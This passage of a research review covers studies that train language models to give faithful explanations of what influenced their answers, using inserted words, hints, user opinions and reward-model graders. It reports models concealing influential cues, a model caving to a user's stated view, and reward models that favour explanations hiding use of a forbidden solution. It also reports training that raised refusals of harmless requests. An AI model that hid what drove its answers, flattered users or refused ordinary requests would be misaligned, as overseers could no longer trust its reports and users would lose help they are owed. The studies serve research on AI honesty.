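5. Give a reward of 1 if both are true or neither is, and 0 otherwise.

To score the result, they used a measure from Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, the correlation between influence and mention. Here is an invented example with 200 insertions:

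| | Explanation mentions the insertion | Explanation does not |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion changed the answer | a = 80 | b = 20 |
| Insertion changed nothing | c = 20 | d = 80 |

correlation = (ad − bc) ÷ √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

This gives 6,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.6. If the model mentioned every insertion, b and d would be 0, and if it mentioned none, a and c would be 0. In both cases the top and bottom of the fraction would be 0, so the correlation is strictly undefined, but researchers treat it as zero. Mentioning half the insertions at random would put 50 in every cell and also score zero. Siegel and colleagues proved that a model's expected score can't be above zero unless its mentions carry some information about influence.

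The correlation also depends on how often insertions change the answer. If only one in ten did, mention rates of 80% and 20% would give a correlation of 0.41 instead of 0.6, although the likelihood ratio would still be 4. Cheah and colleagues therefore made sure half their insertions had changed the answer. Otherwise a model might have collected most of the reward by never mentioning an insertion.

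### Answering yes or no and explaining freely

Before trying the reward, Cheah and colleagues trained separate copies of the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The correlation between these answers and the truth rose from near zero to as high as 0.667. But when the same copies explained their decisions, they generally did not mention the insertions that had changed those decisions. They often gave stock replies, such as saying that the inserted word had not affected the decision.

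The reward did get models to mention influential insertions:

| Correlation of influence with mention | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words, same tasks | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Inserted words, new tasks | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Opinions, same tasks | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Opinions, new tasks | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

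Qwen achieved the best result, 0.691, when explaining the influence of opinions on new tasks. If omissions and false mentions occurred at equally high rates, Qwen would have mentioned about 85% of the opinions that had changed its answer and 15% of those that hadn't, a likelihood ratio of about 5.5.

Training on one kind of insertion did little for the other. On the same tasks, the largest improvement after such a switch was Llama's, from about 0.05 to 0.178, while Qwen's scores barely changed. (The paper's text says that this Llama model trained on words and was tested on opinions, while its table has it the other way round.)

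The gap between the model's yes-or-no answers and its free explanations resembles the gap Dienes and colleagues found between people's answers about the next letter and the rules they stated freely. But those people had no reminders when they stated their rules, while the model has the inserted word in front of it. Its situation is closer to that of the students who named Tide after studying "ocean" and "moon" and remembered the pair but didn't give it as a reason.

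The comparison is limited because nobody had trained those people to answer the prompted questions. Training on thousands of one-word answers may have made the models worse at explaining anything. Cheah and colleagues mention that this training might have shortened explanations, but they did not check. The models' skill at yes-or-no questions also transferred poorly to new tasks, where none of the trained copies scored above 0.14.

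Training models to give one kind of explanation has also improved another kind. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, hid each word of a text in turn to find the one that most affected a model's classification, then trained the model to name that word. After training, hiding the word that their larger model named reversed its classification of a tweet's mood 26% of the time, up from 14%. This is close to the most one could expect, since hiding the word they had measured as most influential reversed only about 30% of classifications. The training also made models better at rewriting the text to reverse the classification. Training on the correct classifications brought little or no improvement, so the benefit came from the explanations.

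### Mentioning a word and admitting its influence

Cheah and colleagues used a generous test, counting any appearance of the inserted word as a mention. One question was about Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions. A model first answered that Remy would want to give them "in an organized fashion". The researchers inserted "tutorially" before "organized", and the model switched to another option. After training, the model explained that Remy would carry on without needing to give directions in a "tutorially organized fashion".

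The explanation contains the word and earned the reward. But it only repeats the option the model had turned down, and a reader would not learn from it that the model had preferred that option until the odd word appeared there. Some of the improvement may therefore come from repeating the right words. The improvement isn't simply copying, though, since the trained models' explanations became shorter and did not overlap more with the prompt.

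### Has the model learned to spot suspicious insertions?

A model could also earn the reward by learning which insertions usually change answers. This is easy for opinions, because they always favoured a wrong answer and the model's own answer was already in the text when it wrote the explanation. If the answer agreed with the opinion, the opinion had probably changed the answer. A model that mentioned the opinion whenever the two agreed would score very well, and so would an outsider who had read only the prompt and the answer.

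This shortcut would work just as well on new tasks, which is where Qwen got its best score. For inserted words, which offer no such shortcut, the training hardly carried over to new tasks. But Llama scored only 0.25 for opinions on new tasks, and it should have done much better if it had learned the shortcut. Cheah and colleagues don't report how well another model could have done, so their scores can't establish privileged access.

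Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They added a line such as "Hint: B" to exam questions and recorded whether Qwen3-8B's answer changed when the hint was removed and, if so, what the new answer was. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B and one of Llama 3.1 8B to predict these outcomes.

| Model predicting Qwen's answers | Whole prediction right | Score for predicting whether the answer changes (out of 100) |
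|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained | 83.4% | 87.0 |
| Llama, trained | 58.1% | 70.5 |
| Qwen, untrained | 8.9% | 44.4 |

Removing the hint changed the answer in about half the cases, but the untrained Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of them. Most of the improvement from training did not require privileged access, because Llama achieved it too. Privileged access might explain the 25-point difference between the two trained models.

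Even those 25 points have a more ordinary explanation. Qwen can predict what it would have answered without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question again, while Llama has to predict Qwen's answers, including the wrong ones.

Another of their experiments suggests that a similar model can describe a model's internal patterns as well as the model itself can. They trained several models to describe what kind of text activates a given pattern inside Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 at describing its own patterns, and its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77. Qwen scored 70, and a far larger Llama model scored at most 74. Li and colleagues attribute these differences to how closely a model's internal activity matches that of the model it describes.

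Two later studies offer evidence on whether training can connect a model's reports to its decisions. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), models learned to report a simple signal inside the network. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct reports produced causal bypassing, in which the reports are right but don't depend on the signal. Intervening during training reduced this problem. Training models to report accurately may therefore not be enough to make their reports depend on the signal.

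*Introspective Coupling* reports more encouraging results from training a model only on explanations of how cues had affected the original model. When the model's behaviour later changed, its explanations changed too. If it had only learned a fixed habit of flagging suspicious cues, its explanations would have stayed the same.

### Reasoning that another model can use

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write a chain of thought from which another model, the simulator, can predict how they would have answered without a cue in the question. They added the cue, such as the user's own opinion, to a question with two options. The simulator read the question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicted the answer without the cue. When the prediction was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence,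 with up to ten attempts to produce a correct prediction. Training then made the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely.

Their score also gives no credit for indiscriminate mentioning:

score = √(share of cue-driven answers identified × share of other answers correctly cleared)

For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, it rose by about 35 points on exam questions. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator identified rose from 12% to 87%, while it wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the others. The simulator was then at least 29 times as likely to flag an answer if the cue had changed it than if it had not, so the reasoning is very good evidence about that kind of cue.

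The original problem seems to have been partly habit. When Hase and Potts simply described the test to a large Qwen model, its reasoning became noticeably more revealing, so it could to some extent detect when a cue had been decisive. Training still beat the best prompt by 25 points, and worked for kinds of cue absent from the model's training.

The training worked much less well for cues against an option, such as a fake programmer's note marking it as incorrect. The score for these cues rose only from 53 to 57, while the score for cues in favour of an option rose from 34 to 72. For more general changes, such as asking which option is the least likely instead of the most, predictions improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, even that gain came from the answers becoming more predictable, not from better reasoning. Training on cues did not help with the general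 changes, nor did training on the general changes help with cues.

One of their examples raises a further difficulty. A woman who had eaten the doughnut her husband was saving asked whether this was wrong and said she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model reasoned that it was a minor matter and answered no. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would say yes, but then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no.

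The new reasoning is far more informative. But the model writes that sentence before it answers, so the sentence itself may now cause the "no". In that case, training has given the model a new, more open way of giving in to the user, and we still don't know whether it could have described the old way.

### Changing the report or changing the behaviour

When a model's explanation doesn't match how it classifies, either the explanation or the method can change. The greengrocer could teach her apprentice to say "yellow patch", which is what he goes by, or he could start tapping melons and sorting by the sound, as he says he does. His explanation would be true in both cases, but she could learn from it about the melons he has already sorted only in the first.

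Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, tried both directions. To change only the reports, they trained a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For half the coins, the model also learned to state the probability. For the rest it saw only flips, and its statements about them were poor. They then rewarded it on 40 of those coins according to how well the stated probability, p, fitted its own flips:

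reward = heads × log(p) + tails × log(1 − p)

This score is highest when p, the stated probability of heads, equals the share of heads. If the model produces seven heads in ten flips, a statement of 0.7 scores −6.1 and a statement of 0.3 scores −9.5. On ten coins left out of this training, the model's statements accounted for 64% of the variation in its flips, up from 24% before training. A model that had learned the true probabilities of the 90 other coins did no better (62%). Plunkett and colleagues had improved models' reports of their preferences by training on correct reports, but this training needed only the model's own behaviour.

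In the other experiment, a model stated a rule for handling a type of request, such as requests for hate speech, and separately responded to such requests. A panel of AI judges scored whether the responses followed the rule. When training changed only the rules, they became much more informative. A second model used the rules to write requests that the first model should refuse, and the share it refused rose from 36% to 92%. The gain in predicting the first model's decisions, by Mayne and colleagues' formula, rose from −0.09 to 0.81.

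Training only the responses cut the model's failure rate, the share of harmful requests it complied with on a standard test, from 15% to 0.5%. However, the model also refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 1%, and reading the rules made predictions of its behavior worse (a prediction gain of −0.29). Training the responses and the rules together gave a prediction gain of 0.66 and a failure rate of 3.5%.

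Models' reports can also match their behaviour without being informative. Without safeguards, the models often ended up reporting that their principle was to "be safe", whatever the request, which may have been true but didn't help anyone predict what they would do. Consistency isn't always desirable either. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that training models to behave consistently reduced some kinds of bad behaviour but made them more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

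Training meant to change only a model's explanations can also change its decisions. Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions were influential before training and used those labels throughout. They did not measure whether the models' decisions drifted towards the labels during training. They acknowledge that this may have happened, which would raise the scores even if the models became no better at disclosing what influenced them.

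### Graders reward what they can see

All these methods compare the answers a model gives to two versions of an input. Developers more often train models with a reward model, a network that scores responses by how good they look. The reward model's only input is the text, so it can't measure whether an explanation is faithful.

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave a Llama model maths problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solution. The reward model scored correct answers lower when the explanation mentioned using the book than when it didn't. Training on such scores can therefore encourage a model to leave its use of the book out of its explanations.

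When the researchers used the reward model to choose the best of 16 responses, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that mentioned using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Accuracy rose slightly more when the book did not contain the solution, so the gain came mostly from selecting better mathematics rather than from hidden use of the book.

A second task gives clearer evidence. The model had to choose "his" or "her" for someone whose occupation was named, without relying on stereotypes. Naming the occupation raised the share of stereotyped answers by 7.6 percentage points, and by 20.9 points when the reward model chose the answer. Admissions of this influence rose by only 7 points, so the explanations left out much of the added influence.

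Ferreira and colleagues addressed this by giving the reward model information on whether the answer changed when they removed the solution or the occupation. The reward model could then penalise explanations that concealed the influence, and misleading explanations became less common. But this method requires someone to know which detail to remove, so it can't train a model to disclose an influence that nobody has thought to test, such as a familiar letter pair.
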